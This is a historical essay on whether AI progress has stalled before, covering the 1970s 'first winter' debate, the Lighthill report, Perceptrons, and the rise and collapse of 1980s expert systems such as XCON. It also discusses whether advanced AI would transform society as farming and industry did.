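# Has AI progress stalled before, and would advanced AI transform society? The historical arguments

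## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing aimed at getting machines to do what people need intelligence to do, such as proving a theorem or diagnosing an illness. Researchers have used the name since 1955, and funding and enthusiasm for the field have varied widely over that time. People who argue about its future appeal to this history in two ways.

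Some people argue that the present AI boom may end as earlier ones did, when promoters promised thinking machines within a decade or two and backers then lost interest. Others look much further back, to farming and later industry, which changed how most people lived and made economies grow faster. They argue that advanced AI would bring a change at least as large.

The first question is whether AI's past shows a pattern of stalls, meaning long slowdowns in the field. The second is whether advanced AI would be a societal discontinuity, meaning a change in how fast society changes, or in how people live, comparable to the arrival of farming or industry.

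Both questions are vaguer than they look. Research money, the number of people in the field, public attention, product sales and technical capability can each slow down while the others carry on, so a claim that "AI stalled" means little unless it specifies which of these slowed. The best-known kind of stall, the AI winter, is a period in which funding, commercial interest and public attention fall sharply after a boom. This definition leaves out technical capability because technical work can continue during a winter. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a winter that began at the end of the 1980s, but says that technical work "continued apace".

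"Advanced AI" also covers a range. Human-level machine intelligence means a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence means an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Definitions of these terms vary. The expert surveys that Bostrom reports set a lower bar for the human level, requiring a machine to do only "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person.

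### Why the questions travel together, and why they come apart

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) took up both questions. He predicted machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years, and a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He also acknowledged that the writer Charles Platt had reminded him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Vinge responded by giving dates, saying he would be surprised if such machines appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

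Vinge also described how progress might stall instead of leading to this transformation. If a single neuron does far more computing than most people assumed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Engineers would then be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful computers, none of which ever "woke up". Vinge thought this would probably look like a golden age, but it would also be an end of progress.

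Bostrom takes up the same two questions in the first chapter of his book, which begins with the long history of economic growth and then turns to AI's record of hype and disappointment. He writes that the expected arrival of human-level machines has receded "at a rate of one year per year". He does not put much weight on either history. He thinks the growth record suggests only that another speed-up might be possible, and he says his argument does not depend on fitting curves to it.

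The two questions often come up together because anyone who claims that AI will soon transform society gets asked when, and any date they give invites comparison with earlier forecasts. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing and a sceptic about the current boom, makes this comparison in *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, published in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society. He sets a forecast that Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, made in 1960 beside forecasts that the technology executives Sam Altman and Elon Musk made in 2024. He thinks today's talk of human-like AI revives a dream from the field's early days, and he ties it closely to the idea of a technological singularity that Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made popular. Ted Senator is open to the present boom ending in either disappointment or transformation. His conference paper *Implications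 for AI Research* (2026) lists three ways for a boom to end: disillusionment, a realistic settling-down, or what he calls explosion, in which the technology meets or beats expectations and transforms the world. He thinks expert systems, the AI product of the 1980s, ended in disillusionment, while the internet ended in explosion after some early difficulties.

These are separate questions. The first is about the pace of AI research, and the second is about what would happen to society if advanced AI existed. AI could stall for thirty years and then transform society. Bostrom points out that AI may still come even though people predicted it too early. Their mistake shows only that the problem was harder than the pioneers thought, and how hard it is remains an open question.

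Neural networks are an example of an approach that stalled for years and later succeeded. These systems of adjustable numerical connections, whose values come from training on data, date back to the 1950s, but by the 1980s they had vanished from the leading AI textbooks. One textbook author, Elaine Rich, wrote in 1983 that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded, so she would say no more about such networks (Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Communications of the ACM). Neural networks now underlie nearly everything that people call AI.

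The two questions are also independent because AI can succeed at something without changing society much. In the late 1950s several experts believed that whoever built a successful chess machine would have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it was a special-purpose program on fast hardware that could do nothing else. Senator gives the example of programs that diagnosed illness, which did little for doctors because diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job.

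The two questions are connected in one way: if AI stalled permanently below the human level, the largest claims about its effect on society would be wrong. But a record of temporary stalls, each followed by a recovery, is weak evidence for a permanent one, though it can make people more careful about predicting dates.

### Three kinds of AI and a short chronology

The term "artificial intelligence" has always covered more than one technique. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the funding proposal that introduced the term, listed several different lines of attack. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words according to rules, and they also asked how to arrange a set of artificial neurons to form concepts. John McCarthy later said he chose the name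 partly to escape association with cybernetics, an older field whose leading figure, Norbert Wiener, he preferred neither to follow nor to argue with. Haigh quotes this remark in a set of lecture slides, *Artificial Intelligence*, to support his view that AI works like a brand, which people attach to different products at different times.

Symbolic AI consists of programs that manipulate symbols using explicit rules that people wrote. An early example, the Logic Theorist, proved most of the theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics.

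An expert system is a symbolic AI program that performs a narrow task using rules drawn from human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford built one called Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. A "knowledge engineer" built such a system by interviewing specialists, writing down what they knew as rules, and running the rules on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the error back through the rules and asked the specialist what to change. The reasoning program was separate from the rules, so Feigenbaum's group could reuse Mycin's with rules for another subject. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional. In practice, the systems were unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered, and they could not learn.

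A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron, from the late 1950s, took in images through a 400-pixel camera, passed them through 512 adjustable weights and produced eight outputs. Training adjusted the weights so that the outputs fitted the examples better. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights can recognise only a limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove this limit but make it unclear which connections caused an error, because each output then depends on many of them at once. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams brought wide attention to a solution, backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate a correction for each weight. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Haigh tells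 this history in *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM.

The difference matters for the question about stalls because expert systems were the product that boomed and collapsed in the 1980s, while the current boom rests on neural networks. Anyone who predicts another collapse on the basis of that one has to hold that its main cause was something the two booms share, such as inflated promises or the need for the fastest computers available, rather than the practice of writing rules by hand.

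McCarthy and his colleagues wrote their proposal in August 1955, and the workshop met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the next summer. In 1960 Simon predicted that within "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over any human function in an organisation. American funding for machine translation dried up after a critical report in 1966, and in a 1973 report to a British research council the mathematician James Lighthill opposed funding the field's larger ambitions. Many accounts, including Senator's, put a first AI winter in the years that followed, but in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh denies that it happened. Expert systems set off a commercial boom in the early 1980s, and governments joined in, Japan with its Fifth Generation project and the United States with its Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983.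 The boom had collapsed by the end of the decade, and Haigh estimates that the slump that followed lasted two decades. Researchers kept working, often under other names such as machine learning or pattern recognition, and in 1996 neural networks from Bell Labs went into commercial machines that read cheques. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a deep network called AlexNet in an image-recognition competition and beat every rival by a wide margin. Investment followed, eventually on a larger scale than in the 1980s. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind the large language models that followed.

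### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

People on both sides also argue from curves of computer power, economic output, and the pace of invention. Three shapes come up often, and they differ in how the growth rate changes as the quantity gets bigger.

In exponential growth, a quantity grows by the same percentage at each step, such as 25%, so its doubling time (the time it takes to double) stays constant. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. In logistic growth, the percentage growth rate falls as the quantity nears a ceiling, which gives an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off.

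The table shows all three starting at 100. Each gains 25% in the first step, and the logistic curve has a ceiling of 500.

| Step | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 156 | 167 | 154 |
| 3 | 195 | 250 | 186 |
| 4 | 244 | 500 | 221 |
| 5 | 305 | no finite value | 257 |
| 10 | 931 | none | 408 |

After *t* steps, the value is 100 × 1.25^*t* on the exponential curve, 500 ÷ (5 − *t*) on the hyperbolic curve and 500 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.75^*t*) on the logistic curve.

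In the hyperbolic column, the quantity first doubles after 2.5 steps, then after another 1.25, then after another 0.625, and the endless series of doublings fits inside five steps. At step five the formula divides by zero. No real economy or computer becomes infinite, so a hyperbola that fits past data well has to stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity. The fit can still show that the percentage growth rate has been rising, while in an exponential it stays constant. Writers often use these terms loosely. Vinge called the runaway he expected "exponential", but he also described each generation of machines creating the next on a still shorter time scale, which is the hyperbolic pattern.

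Early data can hardly distinguish the three. At step two the values are 154, 156 and 167, and a measurement error of ten per cent would hide the differences. The logistic case is especially hard to recognise because the ceiling barely affects growth until the quantity gets near it. If the ceiling is raised from 500 to 5,000 and the first step stays the same, the logistic curve reaches 300 after five steps, against 305 for the exponential. Even with a ceiling of 500, the quantity adds more in each of the first five steps than in the one before, so growth appears to accelerate in the raw numbers while the percentage gain falls steadily from 25% to 16%.

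A stall in technical capability is a fall in the growth rate, whether the curve later levels off for good, as a logistic does, or picks up again. The claim that advanced AI would transform society usually requires the growth rate to rise. Exponential growth at a constant rate can already have large effects. Bostrom calculates that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the fifty years before he wrote, the world would be about 34 times richer by 2100 than it was then. A break like the ones that came with farming and industry would require growth to follow something like a hyperbola for a while, or to jump from one exponential to a much steeper one, as Bostrom says it has done twice before.

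## What an AI winter is, and whether the 1970s were one

The phrase "AI winter" first described a collapse that people feared might come. In 1984, during the expert-system boom, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel at its annual meeting about how the boom might end. The transcript was published as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues' *The Dark Ages of AI* (1985). Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, opened with a worst case set five years ahead. In it, the Strategic Computing Initiative collapses because its self-driving vehicles "fail to roll", and Japan gives up on the Fifth Generation project. Every startup fails, big companies lose interest, and funding for anything connected with AI disappears, so researchers hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said that some people called this the AI winter, a play on nuclear winter, the global cooling that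 scientists feared a nuclear war would cause. He thought neither this scenario nor a milder version of it was very likely.

Roger Schank, also at Yale, feared instead that fewer and fewer people were working on the hard scientific problems, which he thought would be the real dark age. An official from the Pentagon's research agency had told him that it had more research money than there were researchers to spend it. Large companies were setting up AI groups, many of them staffed by people who had read an AI book but had no training in the field. Schank expected those groups to disappoint and the company presidents to complain to senior defence officials.

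McDermott was describing a loss of funding, sales and reputation, and Schank a shortage of scientists while money was plentiful. Each of the five things that can stall has to be measured differently. Historians can track funding through grants and contracts, sales through company revenue, the number of researchers through professional society membership and conference registrations, and public attention through how often books and newspapers mention AI. Technical capability is the hardest to measure, because it means comparing what programs could do at two dates, on tasks that weren't chosen to make them look good. The measures diverged after the 1980s boom collapsed. Sales and startup funding slumped, but Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that he has seen no evidence of AI courses disappearing from universities.

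Writers later applied the term to the 1970s as well, and online summaries often date a first winter from 1974 to 1980. The case for a winter in that period rests mainly on four events: a report on machine translation, a book about neural networks, a change in American law, and Lighthill's report to the British research council.

### Machine translation and perceptrons

In 1966 a panel called ALPAC reviewed machine translation for its sponsors, the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA. It found that no one had yet translated general scientific text by machine or was about to. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their widely used AI textbook that the American government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes them in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, which compares several histories of AI for the grant-maker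 Open Philanthropy.

This loss of money was real and followed a real technical failure, but it affected only one application of AI. Most histories describe the mid-1960s as the field's golden age.

Neural networks lost their backing a few years later. People usually blame *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book in which Minsky and Papert proved the limits of networks with one layer of weights. One such limit appears in a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. The unit multiplies them by weights *a* and *b*, adds the results, and switches on if the total is above a threshold *t*. Suppose it should switch on only when exactly one input is 1.

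- With one input at 1, the total is *a* or *b*, so both must be above *t*, and *a* + *b* must be above 2*t*.
- With both inputs at 0, the total is 0 and the unit must stay off, so *t* is at least 0, and 2*t* is at least as large as *t*.
- With both inputs at 1, the unit must again stay off, so *a* + *b* can be no larger than *t*.

The first two conditions imply that *a* + *b* is greater than *t*, which contradicts the last one. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training the unit for longer can't help.

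Russell and Norvig say the book soon reduced funding for neural-network research to almost nothing. Papert (1988) complained that people had read it as proof that the whole approach was dead, when he and Minsky had "demonstrated something much less than this". He accepted that what the book suggested beyond its proofs was misleading.

Mikel Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) asks why the stronger reading won. It argues that the proofs did not settle the matter, since researchers close to the work could interpret them in different ways. In Olazaran's account, the view that networks were a dead end became official because symbolic AI was establishing itself as a field, with its own authorities and its own system for allocating resources. Haigh's work on early textbooks, in Communications of the ACM, fits this account. He found seven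 AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, whose eight authors all had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Three had written their doctorates under Minsky.

If Olazaran is right, the stall in neural networks was largely a shift of money and people from one kind of AI to another. That shift hurt neural network research, and may have hurt AI in the long run given what neural networks later achieved, but it is poor evidence that AI as a whole shrank.

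### The Pentagon changes its rules

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world put together, and most of it went to MIT and Stanford. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA funded well-connected groups informally, without competitive review or asking for specific results. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had taught at MIT. He sent MIT a great deal of money and later returned there to run an ARPA-funded project.

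Congress ended this because its members worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research. They barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Haigh dates this law to 1973. Historians of AI usually call the restriction the Mansfield Amendment. ARPA became DARPA (the D stands for Defense) and attached more conditions to its money, while responsibility for basic research moved towards the civilian National Science Foundation.

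Congress was not passing judgement on AI, so the change is weak evidence about whether the research was going badly. But AI was unusually exposed to it, because the field depended on expensive computers and a few sponsors, and had no products that might have attracted other backers. At SRI, a research institute in California, ARPA's funding for a robot project ended. Peter Hart, who had worked there on an influential search method, stayed in AI and made his name with Prospector, an expert system for geologists.

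### The Lighthill report

The Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was getting more and more applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an independent view from outside the field. Lighthill spent about two months reading and corresponding, and finished in July 1972. The council published his survey with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

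Historians question how independent Lighthill's report was. Edinburgh, home of Britain's leading AI group, was pressing for an expensive American computer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions that the Science Research Council was worried about the cost. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered him before he began. Haigh goes further and says that the report's purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's Edinburgh laboratory. Lighthill may not have needed much steering, since Agar also shows that throughout his career he believed the best research was closely tied to practical problems, and much of AI was not.

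Lighthill sorted the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out chemical structures. Category C was the use of computers to model the brain and nervous system. Category B lay between them. He called it both a "bridge" and "building robots", though it also included chess programs, language programs and general problem-solving. He thought A and C had produced respectable work, though less than people had hoped, and that B had failed. Since B was the link between A and C, he concluded that AI was hardly a single field and expected it to split up over the next twenty-five years. Agar notes the irony that Michie had divided the field in almost the same way for the same council in the mid-1960s, drawing it as a dumbbell whose two weights were joined by a bridge marked with a question mark.

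The main technical argument concerns what Lighthill calls the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the pieces grows far faster. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex who wrote the longest reply, put the argument in terms of search. If a program has *n* options at each step and must look *r* steps ahead, it faces *n*^*r* possible paths. The table shows how long a computer would take to check every path at a million paths a second, first with ten options per step and then with three.

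| Steps | Paths, 10 options | Time | Paths, 3 options | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 243 | under a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 10^20 | 3.2 million years | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
| 40 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^26 years | 1.2 × 10^19 | 385,000 years |

Faster hardware barely helps. With ten options at each step, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further in the same time. A heuristic helps much more by reducing the number of options, for example from ten to three. The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, who also replied to Lighthill, gave the example of finding a letter from the research council by looking first in the file with the council's name on it. The rule sometimes fails, but it saves searching the whole office. But the last row of the table shows that a heuristic can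 merely postpone the explosion.

Lighthill knew about heuristics but thought they counted against AI, because the programs that worked relied on a great deal of knowledge that people had put into them. Dendral, which inferred chemical structures, succeeded because its makers had studied one narrow subject in detail. The best chess programs played like good English club players, but they judged positions with a formula that people had derived from experience, so Lighthill credited people with the intelligence and the computer with speed. He admired SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program for conversing about simulated coloured blocks, but noted that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about that tiny world. A general-purpose program seemed to him "as remote as ever".

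John McCarthy, by then running AI research at Stanford, answered Lighthill in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974). He thought Lighthill's categories left out AI's actual subject, which was how to represent information and solve problems, whatever the application and whether the solver was an animal or a machine. He wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had invented heuristics to deal with it. He also addressed one of Lighthill's favourite comparisons, the automatic landing system that conventional engineers had built for aircraft. McCarthy argued that the system worked because radio signals fixed the aircraft's position relative to a straight, clear runway, and that an aircraft would need AI to land on an unfamiliar dirt strip that might have cows or potholes on it.

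McCarthy rated the field's success as only moderate. Under the heading "Did We Deserve It?" he complained that people wrote papers announcing that a computer had done something new without explaining how, and that inventors of general schemes for intelligence kept publishing predictions that failed.

Sutherland agreed with Lighthill that no one could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics, and that there was little first-class basic AI research in Britain. But he thought learning how to put knowledge into programs was a scientific problem worth funding, and he called Lighthill's doubt that heuristics could ever cope with very large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith". I think Sutherland had the stronger argument here. The count above rules out checking every path, but it cannot show how good a heuristic might become, or that a machine could never learn one.

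Lighthill's predictions had mixed results. He reported a widespread view that no highly general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge would arrive in the twentieth century, and none did. Complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are for computers, gave his main argument some support. Theorists showed that many key problems in planning, learning and reasoning belong to a class for which the running time of every known exact method can grow explosively. But he also wrote that recognising handwritten characters looked "completely out of reach", and neural networks were reading handwritten cheques within the twenty-five years his forecast covered. Winograd later came to hold something like Lighthill's view of SHRDLU, saying that he had carefully scripted its famous conversation and that the program was never reliable even in its world of blocks.

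According to some histories that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used the report as the basis for ending support for AI at all but two universities. An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, lasting almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major programme came only in September 1982, with a review meeting that led to the AI part of the government's Alvey computing programme.

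Lighthill remembered it differently. In a letter of November 1982 that Agar found, he claimed that his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie sidelined. But he was hardly a neutral witness, and a month earlier Needham and a colleague had recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which casts doubt on his claim.

### Did a first winter happen?

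Haigh accepts that most of these events happened but denies that they amount to a winter. He argues in Communications of the ACM that historians have focused on a few elite laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, and have mistaken those laboratories' troubles for the whole field's. So he looked for figures that covered more people.

His best evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership grew by roughly 19% a year before Lighthill's report and 23% a year afterwards, when the winter was supposedly at its worst. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by 1978 one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in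 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, after a pause in the mid-1960s.

Ron Ohlander's remarks for DARPA at the 1984 panel offer some further support. He listed several ways the boom might end, including a return to conditions of four or five years earlier, which he treated as a milder outcome than McDermott's winter. That would have been about 1980, the supposed end of the first winter, so Ohlander does not seem to have remembered that time as a winter.

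Still, SIGART's membership doesn't measure research funding, so its growth is compatible with serious cuts at MIT, Stanford and Edinburgh. Haigh himself says that the most visible laboratories may have suffered. Those laboratories mattered more than their numbers suggest. At the 1977 conference, participants in the Dartmouth workshop and two generations of their students gave at least six of the nine invited papers. Some of SIGART's growth also came from the wider expansion of computing. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later, a rise of about 20% a year, so AI may have grown little faster than the supply of students.

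Membership also doesn't measure results. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI in 1993, judged that the intelligent machine seemed no closer at the end of the 1970s than it had ten years before. Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT as a first-year student in 1974, recalled finding its AI laboratory in "explosive growth". When he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, researchers were finding that methods that worked in simple demonstrations failed on larger problems. But the decade also produced Mycin and the other early expert systems. Progress towards a general thinking machine stalled while programs for narrow tasks improved, partly because many researchers had given up on the first goal and turned to the second.

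This helps explain why historians date the period so differently. Russell and Norvig call the years from 1966 to 1973 "a dose of reality", so their bad period ends about when the supposed winter begins. Crevier puts the disappointment in the early and middle 1970s. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher at SRI and later Stanford who also wrote a history of the field, calls roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". He agrees that the Mansfield Amendment and Lighthill hurt basic research, but says the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Crevier was writing about the search for a thinking machine and Nilsson about funding and applications, so both could be right.

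By the usual definition, the 1970s were not an AI winter. Attention to AI rose, and there were almost no AI sales that could fall. Funding did fall for machine translation, for neural networks and at some leading laboratories, but there is no good evidence that it fell sharply across the field. The strongest case for a national winter is Britain. The argument that AI goes through repeated winters therefore has only one clear international example before the present boom, the collapse at the end of the 1980s.

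## The collapse of the 1980s boom

The commercial boom in expert systems owed much to XCON, a program that the American computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to check its customers' orders. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that XCON's story appeared in almost every textbook or magazine discussion of expert systems.

### How XCON worked

DEC let customers configure a VAX computer from about 400 components, so most of the machines it sold were one of a kind. Some orders left out an essential part, and others combined incompatible parts. Technical editors had to catch these mistakes and give instructions for assembling each machine. DEC had tried several times to automate the job with ordinary programs and failed. In late 1978 it began talking to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott of the 1984 panel). His paper *The Formative Years*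 (1981) describes how he built the program, which he called R1 and DEC renamed XCON.

The program had a working memory, which described the parts on the order and the partly assembled machine, and a separate store of if-then rules. On each cycle, an interpreter compared all the rules with the working memory, picked one whose conditions all held, and carried out its action. This changed the memory and therefore which rules applied next. One rule applied when the program had chosen a terminal interface but had not yet given it panel space. If a suitable row of sockets had enough free slots, the program went on to check the panel. When two rules applied and one matched everything the other did and more, the interpreter chose the more specific one, on the assumption that its author had written it for that special case.

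This design avoided the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had stressed. Configuring a machine took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each, or roughly 10^477 combinations. XCON hardly searched through these at all. McDermott found that if the program placed the parts in the right order, and had enough knowledge at each step to choose the next one, it never had to undo a choice. XCON could avoid searching only where its rules were complete.

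McDermott's program took more work to complete than he expected. The prototype had about 250 rules, took three person-months to write and could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules, and handling special cases had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. (Haigh puts the first release at 480 configuration rules, so McDermott may have been counting other kinds of rules too.) Six experts then checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980.

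By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, which puts the savings at $25 million a year. DEC claimed more than $40 million a year, but that figure covered both XCON and a related system. Even the lower figure is impressive for a program that took less than a year of one person's time to bring into service.

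McDermott was also lucky in the problem he started with. DEC had a more serious configuration problem with another line of computers, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought that if he had started there, DEC would probably never have adopted the program. XCON's success was therefore weak evidence that the same method would work on another company's problem.

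### Companies and governments join in

Russell and Norvig, whom Muehlhauser quotes, report that by 1988 nearly every major American corporation had its own AI group. DEC had 40 expert systems in use, and DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development. They estimate that the AI industry, including robots, vision systems and specialised hardware, grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

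Few of these systems were like XCON. DuPont's saved an estimated $10 million a year in total, or about $100,000 each. In 1987 Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal wrote in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* that their program was one of "a very few" rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation. That is hard to reconcile with DuPont's hundred systems unless most corporate systems were small or the three engineers knew little about them.

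In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Its engineers wanted machines that would use many processors at once to make logical deductions, and that people could communicate with in ordinary language. Feigenbaum, whose group had built Mycin, led a campaign to convince Americans that the project threatened their computer industry, just as Japanese competition had already damaged their television and motorcycle makers. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He also cofounded three companies in the field. Britain responded to Japan with the Alvey programme, Europe with a joint research scheme called ESPRIT, and the United States with an industrial consortium, MCC, and DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative.

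DARPA sold Strategic Computing to Congress by promising direct military uses. In its plan, DARPA assumed that expert systems, computer vision and language programs already worked well enough for large-scale use and needed only faster computers, which the initiative would also help develop. Self-driving vehicles were to test whether these technologies could work together.

Muehlhauser concludes that the hype of these years was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks, and much less about human-level machines. Even the narrow claims had prominent critics. *Fortune* magazine reported in 1984 that expert systems were the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, but it also reported that Minsky and Schank thought the systems relied largely on twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computing had made practical. The collapse that followed was therefore mostly the failure of a product,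 and it is weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI because few people were making them at the time.

### Why the boom collapsed

XCON kept working, but maintaining it took a lot of labour, as DEC discovered when it took the program over from Carnegie Mellon. Polit gives an insider's account in *R1 And Beyond* (1984). DEC assigned the maintenance to a group of mostly engineers with no expertise in AI, none of whom knew the language McDermott had used. The group needed about a year and a lot of help from the university to take over the work. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of any expert system, and said DEC had "learned the hard way" that it required specially trained people. DEC began training its own staff with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

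Maintaining XCON took more work as the program grew. It had about 2,500 rules when Polit described it and 6,200 by 1987, when Soloway and colleagues reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of them changed every year, or roughly a dozen every working day. They found that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC was already writing a successor in a new language.

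The design suggests why. The interpreter gave priority to the more specific rule, so a new rule could displace an old one in situations the new rule's author had never considered. This could happen even though each rule in principle stood alone and McDermott had found it easy to add new ones. With 750 rules, about 280,000 pairs might clash, and with 6,200 rules, about 19 million might. McDermott had grouped the rules by subtask, which eliminates many of these clashes, but the number still grows much faster than the program.

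By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems. Few other companies could afford that, particularly as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. Customers had bought the software to reduce their need for scarce experts, but they had to hire scarce experts of another kind to maintain it. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which also went from disputed theory to university prototypes to startups around the same time. Database companies such as Oracle thrived, while the market for expert-system software could not sustain itself because most buyers struggled to develop the skills to use it.

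Expert systems were also brittle, meaning that they failed abruptly in cases their designers had not foreseen. Supporters had hoped they would be more flexible than conventional programs. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, give the example of a payroll program that contains the tax rules but can't tell an employee what two more deductions would save unless someone recodes it. Keeping the rules separate, as XCON did, was supposed to provide that flexibility, but XCON had no way to test whether it had succeeded. It treated a subtask as finished once no more rules for it applied, so if a rule was missing, it could leave out a part that a person would have noticed.

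Doug Lenat tried to overcome brittleness by giving programs far more knowledge. In his Cyc project, which MCC backed, he set out to write down everyday common sense in a form that a program could reason with. He estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc could learn the rest by reading. Cyc has since grown to 30 million rules, and a private company still sells licences for it, but it never fulfilled that plan. Haigh suggests this may be partly because nobody could make so large a body of knowledge consistent.

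The hardware companies also faced competition from general-purpose computers. Many AI researchers programmed in Lisp, and two companies that came out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. By the later 1980s, ordinary workstations ran Lisp well enough for much less money, just as interest in expert systems was weakening. Lisp Machines went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics shrank. Their decline reflected the rapid improvement of general-purpose computers as much as the state of AI.

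At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, the flagship of Strategic Computing. Drew McDermott had imagined something very close to this in 1984. Speech recognition had gone well, but other parts of the initiative had disappointed, and federal budget cuts added to the pressure. DARPA's leaders quietly moved the money towards high-performance numerical computing. The Fifth Generation project lasted into the 1990s and built parallel machines for logical deduction, but they were little used outside the project.

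### How deep the slump was

Haigh's articles in Communications of the ACM give three measures of the decline.

| Measure | High point | Decline | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | lowest around 1999 | early 2010s |
| "Artificial intelligence" in English-language books | late 1980s | below a third of the peak by 2010, and still falling | after 2010 |
| Turing Awards for AI | 1994, to Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy | none from 1995 to 2010 | 2011, to Judea Pearl |

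Attendance is the best of these measures, because people had to pay to travel to a conference and think it worth their time. Attendance fell for about thirteen years and took about as long to recover. Research grants also became harder to get, which affected graduate students and young researchers most. Together with the slump in sales and startup funding, these declines amount to a real AI winter.

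The Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, is a poor guide to how fast a field is moving because it often comes decades after the work. Pearl won his for research he had begun by the mid-1980s. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 award for work on neural networks, much of it done during the sixteen years when no one won for AI. That gap shows how little the selection committees thought of AI at the time, and later committees disagreed with them.

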